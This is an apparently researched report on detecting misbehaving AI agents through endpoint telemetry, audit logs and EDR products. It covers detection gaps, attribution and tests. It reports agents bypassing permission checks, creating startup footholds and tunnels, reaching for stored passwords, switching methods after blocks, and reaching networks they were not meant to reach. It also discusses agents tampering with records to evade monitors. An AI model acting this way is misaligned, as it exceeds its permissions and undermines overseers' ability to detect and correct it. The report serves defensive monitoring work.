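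Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, partly because the company monitored internal use. It acknowledged that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believed. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

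METR's review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR judged the monitoring from the company's description of it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says nothing was redacted and no conclusions were changed. A judgement that depends on a model's limited capabilities also needs repeating whenever a stronger model arrives.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence of misbehavior in reasoning, logs and other telemetry, because current models are still bad at hiding what they do. Rein advises developers to treat transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and to protect the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure.

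### What independence adds and gives up

An independent record is most obviously useful for factual questions that are hard to answer from transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude had reached the real internet by mistake. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity.

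With a network log kept outside the test environment, an investigator could see which machines had contacted the internet without searching the agents' text. To judge Claude's conduct, the investigator would also need to know that its instructions had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which the log would not show.

Endpoint telemetry also normally records the time of each event, which makes it easier to work out which agent acted first or to match an action to a victim's logs. OpenAI's transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct when each action happened.

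Ordinary security monitoring has already caught at least one agent misbehaving. In a misconfigured AISI test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. AISI says this triggered a security alert in its own systems. The institute was also using a separate monitor to look for cheating, and it treats that monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

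An organisation that relied only on independent records would lose the earliest warning, most of the evidence about motive, and the user's request. The request is the easiest to preserve safely, because a person wrote it and the organisation can store a copy before the agent starts.

A fair comparison would test several monitors on the same runs. One would receive only host and network telemetry, another only the tool-call record, another the full transcript with reasoning, and the last all of these. The runs would include planted footholds, disabled protections and staged data among a much larger number of ordinary tasks. Researchers would set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate, then measure how many harmful acts each detected and how long before or after the act it raised the alarm. They would need to repeat the test with agents that could alter their tool-call records, and with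 agents that knew which monitor was in use. If telemetry added detections only when agents had altered their records, its main value would be in detecting acts that tampering would hide. If it also detected acts that the full-transcript monitor missed when the records were intact, companies would have reason to use it on every run.

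## What audit logs capture in agent deployments

A monitor that relies on host and network telemetry can detect an action only if something recorded it. Operating systems, clusters and cloud services have their own audit logging systems, but many record little until an administrator turns them on.

### The main recorders

The Linux kernel has an audit framework that follows rules set by an administrator. The rules name files to watch or system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel to do things like open a file or start another program. When a call matches a rule, the kernel passes a record to a background program that writes it to a log. The record includes the process, the account it runs under and the account that originally logged in, so investigators can still trace the activity to the right person after someone switches to an administrator account. Most activity that no rule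 covers isn't logged.

Many newer Linux sensors use eBPF programs, which run when the kernel reaches a chosen point, such as the start of a process, and record only what happens there. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool that records when processes start and exit and when ordinary files are read, written or renamed. It doesn't record network connections, so it could show an agent copying a customer database into a new file but not sending that file over the network.

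Parts of Windows publish events through a facility called Event Tracing for Windows, and security products subscribe to the ones they need. System Monitor (Sysmon), a Microsoft tool, writes a more selective log of process starts, network connections, new files and registry changes. Microsoft now builds Sysmon into Windows but leaves it off by default. Sysmon doesn't analyse what it records, as the trade publication Techzine notes, so a company needs another product to raise alerts.

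Apple's Endpoint Security interface supplies process and file events to security products that Apple has authorised. Some events are notifications, while others are requests for permission, which let a product block a program from starting or a file from opening. Monitoring network traffic on a Mac requires a separate interface.

Other recorders cover activity beyond a single machine. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, can log each request to its API server, the program through which people and software control the cluster. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that an entry can show who made a request, when, from where and what it affected. The log would show an agent starting a new container or reading a stored password, but not a process writing a file inside a running container, because that write doesn't go through the API server.

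CloudTrail does a similar job for Amazon's cloud. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, CloudTrail records management events by default, such as someone creating a user account or deleting a virtual machine. Routers, firewalls and cloud networks can produce flow records, which list the addresses at each end of a connection, the times and the amount of data, but not the data itself.

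### One file write, from system call to stored event

Suppose a coding agent on a Linux server writes a script into a folder whose contents run when the server starts. With a tool like Agent-Warden, the record forms as follows:

1. The harness starts a shell to run the agent's command. The tool has already marked the agent's process, and the shell inherits the mark.
2. The shell opens the file and makes a write system call. The kernel checks the shell's permissions and writes the data.
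3. The tool's eBPF program runs as the call returns. It confirms that the write succeeded and copies the mark to the inode, the kernel's own entry for the file. The mark stays if someone renames the file.
4. The eBPF program puts an event into a buffer, from which an ordinary program outside the kernel reads it. That program adds a link between the shell and the file to a graph of the agent's activity.

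A commercial sensor would also send the event to a central service, usually with the file's path, the user and the parent process. Events can go missing on the way if the machine produces them too fast.

The stored event normally shows that the shell wrote the file but not what the script contains, so an investigator needs the file itself or a copy. This is why Sophos could not establish the purpose of Cursor's start-up script.

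Other tools would record the same act differently. If a rule watches the folder, the Linux audit framework logs when a program opens a file there for writing, but not each write, because that would flood the log. It can also log attempts that the kernel refused, which Agent-Warden ignores to avoid false links. Refused attempts matter to a security team because a series of them may be the first sign that an agent is testing what it is allowed to do.

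Agent-Warden's marks are most useful after the agent has exited. If another process reads the script while the server is still running, that process picks up the mark, so an investigator can connect it to the agent. In a controlled test, Cui and colleagues reconstructed such a chain, which the application's own trace had missed. But a backup program that read the script would pick up the mark too. The researchers accept such false links and say that a mark shows a causal association, not necessarily a transfer of data between processes. A restart erases the marks, because the kernel holds them in memory. The script in this example runs only when the server starts, so an investigator would have to trace it to the agent by finding the original write in events stored before the restart.

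### Four deployments compared

For an agent that a company runs or hires, the table shows where evidence of each kind of misbehaviour would appear and who owns that evidence. The entries apply if the company has put sensors on its own machines and switched on the optional logs.

| Deployment | Foothold | Disabled protection | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a laptop | Endpoint sensor (security team) | Endpoint sensor, or its sudden silence at the central service (security team) | Endpoint sensor (security team); flow records, if traffic crosses the company network (network team) |
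| Agent in a container | Host sensor (security team); Kubernetes audit log for new containers and accounts (platform team) | Host sensor (security team); Kubernetes audit log for changes made through the cluster (platform team) | Host sensor (security team); cluster flow records (platform team) |
| Agent in a short-lived virtual machine | Sensor inside the machine (security team); cloud control-plane log for new accounts and machines (cloud team) | Sensor inside the machine, until it stops (security team); cloud control-plane log for changed settings (cloud team) | Cloud flow records and storage access logs (cloud team) |
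| Agent hosted by a software provider | Application and sign-in logs for new accounts and permissions (customer); machine logs (provider) | Application log for changed settings (customer); machine logs (provider) | Application log, if it covers downloads and messages (customer); network logs (provider) |

The laptop gives the security team the most complete view, because one sensor covers the shell, files and connections. But the employer has to manage the machine. Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that when people run agents on their own hardware, no provider controls the log, and the same person supplies, uses and oversees the agent. That person may have the only record.

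When agents run in containers, a security team may own the host sensor while a platform team owns the cluster's audit log. An investigator needs both to follow an agent that reads a password in one container and uses it to start another. The company may not control what the cluster log contains. Google Cloud's *Audit policy* explains that Google supplies the policy that the API server follows on its managed Kubernetes service.

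A sensor on the host records little of what happens inside a virtual machine, so the company needs to build a sensor into the image from which each machine starts. That sensor has to send its events elsewhere before the operator deletes the machine. Deletion also removes any foothold on the machine's disk, but not footholds outside the machine, such as a new cloud account or a change to the image that later machines will use. Control-plane logs are therefore more important for these machines than for a laptop.

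When a software provider hosts the agent, the customer has no machine to put a sensor on. If the agent emails a confidential document to the wrong person, the customer depends on the mail application's log. The provider may hold much better evidence, but the customer can see it only if the provider agrees to share it, so a customer who wants it should settle the terms before an incident.

### Gaps in the record

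Even a well-placed endpoint sensor can miss what an agent does through another service's interface. If an agent on a laptop asks a cloud provider to create an administrator account, the sensor may record only an encrypted connection to a familiar address, while the new account appears in the provider's log. Elastic recommends searching Kubernetes and AWS logs for signs of stolen credentials, such as an account reading many secrets in quick succession or a key being used from a new address.

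Audit logs record less than readers might expect unless someone configures them. Kubernetes, for example, logs no requests until an administrator supplies a policy file. The administrator can then choose to record only each request's metadata, add the request body, or add both the request and response bodies. Kubernetes' example policy records only metadata for changes to stored secrets. This omits evidence, but recording the full requests would copy the secrets into the log.

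AWS's free event history records management events but not data events by default. A company that relies on it could see an agent create an account to gain lasting access, but not which files the agent then downloaded from cloud storage. Customers have to turn on logging for data events such as these downloads, and AWS may charge extra for it.

Encryption limits network evidence. Some companies decrypt traffic at a proxy, inspect it and encrypt it again, but this fails with programs that use certificate pinning, which restricts them to certificates specified in advance. A sensor on the machine can often record which files a process opened before it sent encrypted traffic, although that alone doesn't prove the traffic contained their contents.

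Retention periods vary even within one product. Defender for Endpoint keeps six months of data visible in its portal, but analysts can query only the last 30 days through advanced hunting. If a foothold lay unused for two months, an analyst could still review that machine's data in the portal but could not use advanced hunting to search every machine for the original write. In November 2026, Microsoft announced a preview of a wider security service that keeps Defender data for 90 days. AWS's event history also covers 90 days, and shows one geographic region at a time. A company that needs records for longer has to export them before they expire.

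### Attributing events to an agent

A complete log can still leave the investigator unsure which agent acted. On a developer's laptop, process lineage can usually distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's, even though both use the same account. In a cluster, many programs may share a service account (an account for software rather than a person). Elastic warns that if an attacker runs code in one of those programs, the code's actions may appear under that legitimate account. Two agents that share a service account are just as hard to tell apart in a cloud log.

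Giving each agent its own account solves part of this problem, because the cloud log then shows which agent acted. But one agent may work on many tasks, and an investigator also wants to know which task led to the act. Zhang argues that system-call records cannot show this, since they contain no information about the agent's work.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes log entries that tie each tool call to a session, the agent's plan and the permission the call used, and that record how many times the plan has changed since the user approved it. An investigator could then search for every action that used a certain permission after a certain change of plan. The proposal's weakness is that the agent's own software would have to supply most of these details. An investigator could check the entries by matching their times and processes against kernel events. A kernel event from the agent's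 process with no matching tool call would deserve a closer look.

Actions are harder to attribute when agents delegate work. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), Agent A passes a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to request sensitive data from another service. If the log records only B's request, an investigator would blame B without learning that A started the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping such records consistent. It expects developers to build logging that captures tool calls, results and reasoning, and the organisations that deploy agents to configure and protect that logging.

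Some attribution is possible even after the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that someone with the key can identify which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed every agent's identity, a separate measure of attribution fell to between 21 and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Because the method attributes text, it would be little help in finding which agent had changed a setting or deleted a file.

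### Microsoft Defender's coverage of agents

Monitoring coverage can be uneven even when one company supplies most of the tools, as with Microsoft Defender. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), a guide from the security firm Compass Security, lists the agents that Defender can monitor, including cloud agents built with Microsoft's own tools, other companies' agents built with Microsoft's Agent 365 development kit, and coding and desktop agents on employees' machines. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, is not on the list. Its activity goes to a separate audit service, and customers can copy it from there into Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM.

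For cloud agents, Scalzi says customers may need the Agent 365 add-on or the E7 licence, which includes it. Each managed agent gets its own identity with named owners and sign-in logs, which addresses the shared-account problem. Customers still have to connect the data sources and turn on prompt collection for evidence. The default real-time rule only records suspicious actions, so Scalzi suggests adding one that blocks them. Trent, in another guide to the product, notes that real-time protection covers only tool calls that pass through Microsoft's gateway or use tools the customer has registered with Agent 365.

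Microsoft offers discovery and runtime protection as separate features for employees' machines. Discovery inventories agents and the tool servers they are set up to use. Microsoft's *Now generally available* announced in October 2026 that discovery was ready for general use on Windows and macOS and recognised more than 50 agents and tool servers. Runtime protection, which inspects an agent while it works, was still a Windows preview. Both require Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 or a higher licence. Scalzi says runtime protection also needs the test version of Defender and recommends trying it on a few machines first.

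The inventory helps a company find its agents but records little about what they did. The preview version of discovery raised no alerts, and it counted all of a user's sessions with one type of agent on one device as a single agent. In Microsoft's example, Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears as one entry. An analyst who found a suspicious start-up script would need other records to tell which of the 15 projects it came from.

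Runtime protection provides more context by using hooks, which are points where an agent's software lets another program inspect its work. Microsoft says Defender checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and the tool's response, mainly looking for prompt injection. Defender does not use these hooks to monitor the agent's process continuously. Through the hooks, Defender receives the user's request, which the intent view requires, but this information comes from the agent's own software, so a hook would pass on a false command if that software reported one.

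Defender's ordinary sensor remains independent of the agent. Pisinger notes in *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* that without hooks, Defender can still detect an agent's behaviour on the machine, though later and with less context.

Support also differs by agent. Scalzi lists four agents that support hooks, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex command-line tool. Appel, a guide for administrators, lists six, but not Codex. For some agents without hooks, Defender can inspect traffic to the model instead. Appel lists only four applications for this method and says it does not work with certificate pinning or HTTP/3, a newer web protocol.

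Microsoft lists Cursor, the agent whose start-up script Sophos blocked, for discovery, but neither guide lists it for runtime protection. On a laptop with Defender, the company would know that Cursor was installed, and the ordinary sensor could record the script's creation, but the company would have to find the user's request elsewhere. In the cloud, Microsoft also keeps Copilot activity, verdicts on malicious prompts and security alerts in separate tables.

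### Measuring coverage

A company needs more than a list of supported agents to know whether its logs would show a particular act. A tester could have agents carry out harmless versions of known acts, such as creating a start-up item, pausing a test sensor and sending a dummy file to an approved server, and then check the logs for each one. Because the tester knows exactly what the agents did, they can identify any act that was not logged.

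Nian and colleagues propose measures that suit such a test. The action coverage rate is the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the fraction of required details that an investigator can recover for each recorded action. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions that an investigator can trace through the whole chain of responsibility.

Coverage rate, record fidelity and attribution completeness can differ widely for the same logs. Suppose a tester plants 50 acts and finds 45 in the logs, for a coverage rate of 90%. Each entry should contain five fields: the process, the account, the target, the time and the agent session. If every entry lacks only the session, record fidelity is 80%. But if the session was the only link to the user who started the task, attribution completeness is zero.

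Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can decide from the log whether an agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a company may allow agents to create scheduled tasks only with a user's approval. If its logs record every task but no approvals, the company cannot tell from them whether any task was allowed. The test should therefore start by identifying which fields each of the company's rules needs.

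The researchers also measure coverage of the phases of an agent's work, including retries, approvals and handovers to other agents. They acknowledge that this measure alone cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that was not recorded. Planting the phases as well as the acts would make it possible to tell the two apart, at least during the test.

The tester would need to run the same actions in each deployment the company uses, once with default settings and once with the optional logs on, to learn what those logs add. For short-lived machines, the tester should search for evidence only after the operator has deleted them. Repeating every search after 31 and 91 days would show how much evidence remains once the shorter retention periods have passed.

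## How footholds, disabled protections and staged data are detected

An event in a log helps only if a rule or an investigator detects it. The ease of detection depends partly on how long the trace lasts. A foothold stays on the machine until someone removes it, but an upload may finish in seconds, and a disabled sensor shows up mainly as missing data.

### Footholds

To create a foothold, an agent has to store something that will later run or allow a login. The sensor can record the write as it happens, and Elastic has a rule for footholds that appear under AI tools.

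*StepShield* (2026), a dataset of agent misbehaviour, reports that a coding agent added a persistent scheduled job while setting up an automated build system. The paper withholds the organisation's name, so outsiders can't check the account. Scheduled jobs can also be harmless, because many build systems need them. Software updaters, backup programs and chat applications create start-up items too.

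Investigators can find a foothold even if no rule fired. They first list everything on the machine that can run or log in without a person starting it: start-up items, services (background programs run by the operating system), scheduled tasks, user accounts, and stored keys that grant access. They compare this list with a known-good baseline, such as a copy made before the agent started running or the image the company uses to build its machines. Then they date each difference using file timestamps, the system's log of new accounts and tasks, and the sensor's telemetry.

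Suppose the developer's laptop has 41 start-up items and the baseline had 38. Two of the new items are signed updaters that appeared on the days the developer installed a video-call program and a printer. The third is an unsigned script that appeared at 14:32 on a Tuesday, during a coding agent's session. From the date, the investigator can identify which session to examine and which request to look up. File timestamps alone are weak evidence, because a program that can write a file can usually change them, so the investigator should check them against events the sensor had already sent off the laptop.

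A baseline made after the agent began work may already include the foothold, while a very old one will fill the list of differences with software the developer has installed since.

The list also needs to include AI tools' configuration files, which older checklists omit. Elastic warns that an unauthorised tool server added to one of these files can run commands the next time the tool starts. A conventional check of start-up items would not detect the change.

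Periodic listing works less well for things that come and go. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an open-source Windows program that looks for unapproved agents every hour, using configuration files, installed software and the history of programs that have run. A scan took about 154 milliseconds, but an agent that ran intermittently showed up in only about one scan in three. A foothold is easier to find with periodic scans because it persists. But if an agent creates a scheduled task and deletes it before the next scan, only the event telemetry will show it.

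### Disabled protections

An agent might stop the sensor, add an exemption to its settings or switch off another safeguard. The most direct evidence is a record of the change. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends auditing logs for unauthorised configuration and policy changes. If an entry records the account and time, an analyst can check whether an administrator or an agent's process made the change.

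Some of these changes are small. In one case that Elastic reviewed, the coding agent Claude Code was running with its permission checks bypassed when it downloaded an unsigned program and tried to remove the mark that makes macOS check a downloaded file before it first runs. Developers sometimes remove that mark themselves, for example to run a tool that a colleague built.

Sensor health is a second source of evidence. EDR products normally show administrators when each sensor last made contact and whether it is working. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, automated a similar check for a test network. Before each experiment, their program confirmed that it could reach every machine and that Microsoft Defender's sensor was enrolled and healthy.

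The central service can raise an alert when a sensor stops reporting. But a sensor also stops reporting when a user closes a laptop or an operator deletes a virtual machine, so the analyst needs a second source. If the firewall still records traffic from the machine, the machine is running and the problem is with the sensor or its connection to the central service.

Missing events are harder to notice when a sensor is still sending others. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests comparing the events a program sent with those that arrived, since a gap may indicate tampering or loss. The recommendation concerns usage data from AI applications, but it would also work for a sensor that numbers its events. If the central service received events 1 to 400 and then 460 onwards, 59 are missing. The gap alone does not show whether an agent removed them or the network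 dropped them.

Administrators also disable protections for ordinary reasons. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI turned off a group of Windows protections in a test network, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well with nested virtual machines. Prinos and Brush turned off Defender's cloud-delivered protection because Microsoft's updates to it would have interfered with their measurements. In a log, either change could look like Defense Impairment. A company can more easily distinguish such changes from Defense Impairment if it requires a recorded approval for each one.

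### Staging and exfiltration

Elastic's rules cover several steps in moving data from a file to an outside server, starting with the reading of secrets. In the investigation guide for its rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, Elastic tells analysts to check whether the AI tool opened several sensitive folders in sequence, which suggests that it was collecting credentials. In another case from Elastic's review, a Cursor session tried to extract decrypted passwords from the macOS password store and filter them for the access tokens of particular services. Endpoint controls blocked the attempt. But Claude Code also reads that store to fetch its own login token, which Elastic notes is documented, expected behaviour.

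Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* fires when an AI tool starts a process that compresses or encodes data and then tries to connect to an outside address within 30 seconds. The rule searches the logs every five minutes, so an upload that takes a few seconds will usually have finished before the alert appears. The alert can still prompt someone to revoke a stolen password.

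Elastic says legitimate AI workflows "rarely encode data before network communications". This seems optimistic for coding agents, because publishing a software package typically involves compressing and uploading files. In its notes on the rule, Elastic lists data-processing workflows and uploads of training data as harmless causes of alerts, and tells analysts to check whether the machine belongs to someone who develops models.

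The domains an AI tool contacts provide separate evidence. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain*, a rule for macOS, alerts when an AI tool contacts a domain that is new in the logs. A coding agent can do this innocently when it installs an unfamiliar library. Elastic therefore asks analysts using its *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* rule to check whether the domain belongs to a package registry, a mirror or a collection of plug-ins.

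These rules also depend on recognising that the process belongs to an AI tool. Canale and Soulis point out that a home-made agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, with no installer for a rule to list. Behaviour alone could not identify an agent in their tests either, because two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every harmless program that imitated an agent's pattern.

Upload volume can reveal a large data theft. If a laptop that normally uploads 200 megabytes a day sends 40 gigabytes overnight, flow records will show it, although a full backup could look the same. Volume doesn't help detect stolen credentials, because an access key is only a few dozen characters long.

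After an alert, the investigator has to establish what data left. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) lists five things to establish in an exfiltration case: whether it happened, when it started, how much data left, which machines took part and which network protocols carried the data. It proposes using captured network traffic, firewall logs, Windows event logs and Linux system logs as evidence. An endpoint sensor could help establish most of these facts, though encryption may still hide an upload's contents.

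### Elastic's macOS case, 20 to 23 July 2026

Elastic's account of four days on a developer's Mac shows how these signals combine.

| Date | What the telemetry showed | Main alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | VPN and tunnel programs on the machine | Malicious-file alerts for those programs; alerts for commands that explore a system |
| 21 July | A script fetched data from an analytics service; a general-purpose utility wrote to Claude Code's memory file | Suspicious script with a network connection |
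| 22 July | More child processes under AI tools | A spike in low-priority alerts about such processes |
| 23 July | Logins to temporary web addresses, tunnels and new start-up items | Unusual destinations; foothold under an AI tool; process discovery; a malicious-file alert for a second tunnel program |

On 23 July, Claude Code was again running with its permission checks bypassed. Shells it had started opened a tunnel, which gives a program on a laptop a public web address without changing the firewall. They waited for a login page at such an address to respond, logged in with a username and password, and downloaded a summary of advertising spending. They also created start-up items that would keep the application and its tunnels running after the user logged out. One of these items checked that the public address still worked.

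Two searches led Elastic's analysts to the machine. One began with a domain that the agent's processes had contacted and a reputation service had flagged. The other began with a group of related endpoint alerts, including the one for the foothold. Neither starting point was strong on its own, because the domain belonged to a free tunnel provider that both developers and criminals use, and the alerts concerned an agent that developers run all day. Once both searches had reached the machine, the analysts could put the login, the tunnels and the start-up items into one sequence.

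That sequence still has two explanations. A developer may have asked the agent to make a local advertising dashboard accessible remotely. The agent would then need to publish the dashboard, test the login, fetch some figures and make sure the link survived a restart. These steps match the telemetry, and developers commonly use these tunnel providers.

The same events could also have come from an intrusion. The password appeared in the recorded command, and the agent sent it to an anonymous temporary address. The repeated attempts to reach the login page resembled malware checking in with its operator, and the start-up items would have let an outsider keep access. Some status messages were in Russian, which Elastic says made the activity look more like a foreign attacker's, though a Russian-speaking developer would explain them just as well.

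Elastic doesn't choose between the explanations and advises analysts to record both. The developer's original request would probably have shown which was correct, as the intent view would predict. But the security team didn't need to know that before acting, because even on the innocent explanation, the agent had exposed an administrative application to the internet and arranged for it to stay exposed. Elastic recommends treating that as high severity in either case.

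No single detection rule covered the whole sequence. An analyst would have missed it by closing each alert because the parent process was an approved agent. Trusting the malicious-file labels might also have led an analyst to spend the first day investigating ordinary VPN software.

### Public tests of EDR

The best-known public test of EDR is MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, in which testers imitate known attackers against each vendor's product. The latest published round (MITRE, 2025) tested eleven vendors' products against imitations of two human adversaries, the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state espionage group Mustang Panda. It was the first round to include attacks on cloud infrastructure. MITRE publishes the results but does not rank the products.

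Several vendors scored extremely well. Sophos says it detected all 16 steps and all 90 sub-steps, though according to a footnote this was in the "Configuration Change" run, in which vendors can adjust their products. Techzine (2025) considers the scores too high for a difficult test. In 2024, two thirds of participants detected less than half of the activity. By 2025, the weaker participants had left and the average detection rate was almost 100%.

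Some strong vendors left too. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that participation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, and that Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. A rival test from the British firm SE Labs should produce results in January 2027. Its testers imitate known hacking groups and follow each attack from start to finish, to separate products that stop an intruder from those that detect one but let the attack continue.

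Detecting an action is easier than blocking it. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) bases the 37% figure on more than 338 million simulated attacks. Picus sells attack simulation, so it benefits from a low block rate.

A product's score also doesn't account for the people who read its alerts. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes US government testers who gained control of central systems at two organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

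### Autonomous attackers against commercial EDR

In May 2026, Prinos and Brush tested Microsoft Defender, a commercial EDR product, against NodeZero, a commercial program that plans and carries out intrusions autonomously. They ran NodeZero 20 times over nine days against a deliberately vulnerable network of seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, which Defender protected. Between attacks, one of two language models chose which Defender rules to turn on. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero.

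In the first and last attack of each trial, Defender detected 86 to 100% of the matched events and prevented 0 to 15%. One attack produced 4,260 matched events, but NodeZero recorded only about 2,388 actions in the whole campaign, so the matched events must include much besides the attacker's actions. The detection rate therefore can't be the share of attack steps that Defender caught.

The researchers drew three lessons, which are more useful than the percentages.

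EDR telemetry is built for analysts, not for scientific measurement. Defender reports repeated hits on some rules only once an hour for each process. A rule against credential theft fired 55 times during a campaign with 370 credential-theft actions, but the researchers found that mostly or entirely harmless system activity had set it off, so the 15% ratio is not a detection rate. A second rule, against remote execution, fired 47 times for 66 actions, and many of those hits did involve processes that NodeZero had started. Hourly reporting may have hidden more hits. NodeZero also recorded 15 actions as blocked, but Defender's telemetry had no matching block for two of them. The sample is small, but it supports the researchers' advice to check a product's records against the attacker's own.

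Their second lesson is to identify which part of the product produced each block, because a company could otherwise wrongly credit its own rules with protecting it. The rules that the language models chose accounted for only 1.8% of blocks in one model's trials and 0.7% in the other's. Defender's automatic response system, which determines when to restrict a user account, produced the rest.

The third lesson is that the automatic system's behaviour changes. Its blocks rose from 111 to 991 between two attacks run two days apart with the same settings. It also restricted essentially one user account, the one NodeZero had used to enter, and not the attacker's other accounts. Alerts left over from earlier attacks made it more aggressive. In early trials, it isolated machines and stopped NodeZero so often that several attacks produced almost no data. The researchers therefore began clearing old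 alerts between attacks, which makes the experiment easier to interpret but may make Defender look weaker than it would be after several days of suspicious activity.

AISI published a test of more capable attackers in December 2026. Its simulated company network had automated endpoint protection but no security staff. Zorz reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them an easier starting position than intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours. Automated protection did not stop the Astra models, but the test did not establish whether a security team would have intervened during those hours.

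### Agents on their own hosts

In all these tests, the attacker has to break in, whereas a company's own coding agent starts with a legitimate account and runs as an approved program, so EDR has no break-in to detect. No public test appears to have measured a commercial EDR product against an agent that misbehaves on the machine where it is supposed to work.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) comes closest. It scores detectors on system-call records and graphs of how processes and files are connected, both from machines that run their own agents. The researchers plan to release the scores but not the raw telemetry, which is too large, so others could check the calculations but not try another detector on the same data. *StealthBench* (2026), which measures how well language models judge the stealth of hacking agents, lists a comparison with EDR as future work.

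Results from long intrusions probably overstate how well EDR would catch an AI agent that takes only a few harmful steps, because each step gives the product another chance to detect the attack. If a product has an independent 20% chance of detecting each step, it has about a 97% chance of raising at least one alert during a 16-step attack. If an agent's only wrong action is writing one script to a start-up folder, the chance is 20%.

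## Telling misbehaviour from ordinary agent work

A company could improve its odds of catching that one script by turning on more rules and making them more sensitive. But coding agents also read password stores, download programs and create start-up items for innocent reasons, so this would produce more alerts about ordinary work. Endpoint detection is usable on a company's own agents only if analysts can find the real misbehaviour among those alerts.

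### What agents set off on customers' machines

Sophos looked at which of its rules were triggered by AI agents' processes on customers' Windows machines during seven days in June 2026. It counted unique machines, so an agent that triggered a rule fifty times on one laptop counts the same as one that triggered it once.

Credential access made up 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules. Execution, which covers suspicious ways of running code, made up 28.8%. Another 4.1% came from a feature that tightens protection when a machine seems to be under attack. In every case Sophos examined, this feature had stopped a little-known program that did not appear malicious.

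The breakdown was different for Sophos' silent rules, where evasion accounted for 38.5% of hits, command and control (communication with an intruder's server) for 34.0%, and execution for 11.1%. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting child processes and writing command lines that resemble an intruder's.

In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the official Python installer with a built-in Windows utility that intruders often misuse, and a rule blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to a second built-in utility, which another rule blocked. Sophos notes that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

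Codex was fetching a legitimate file from a legitimate site, so its persistence looks innocent in hindsight. The start-up script that Cursor tried to write is harder to dismiss, because Sophos would not expect a coding agent to write to that folder.

The percentages are shares of an unknown total, and Sophos doesn't say how many machines or agent sessions they represent, so readers can't calculate a rate of alerts per session. The data also include no agents known to have misbehaved, so they can't show how many harmful acts the rules missed. Sophos calls the study "a first-pass, short signal dump".

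### Intezer's 94.1% noise

Intezer, a company that sorts security alerts automatically, has published a larger sample. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviews about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers and classes about 73,000 (0.43%) as AI-related.

| Category | Intezer's definition | Share of AI-related alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% |
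| Risk | A genuine exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission checks off | 5.8% |
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% |

About 15 alerts were real attacks. Fishbein found none in which an organisation's own agent had caused a compromise, and describes the attacks as mainly phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait. The AI-related group therefore includes alerts that no agent set off.

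The boundaries between the categories are also loose. Intezer's examples of attacks include a case in which Cursor, apparently while debugging, copied a process's memory in a way that can expose passwords. Its examples of risk include an agent that dumped a Mac's entire password store to read one token. Fishbein also says every alert labelled as credential theft turned out to be legitimate developer work or a misfiring rule, and treats these alerts as noise.

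Severity labels were little help in sorting the alerts. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts rated critical, because a coding agent was setting up a command shell there. Anthropic's genuine installer for the Claude desktop app triggered a ransomware rule at several customers.

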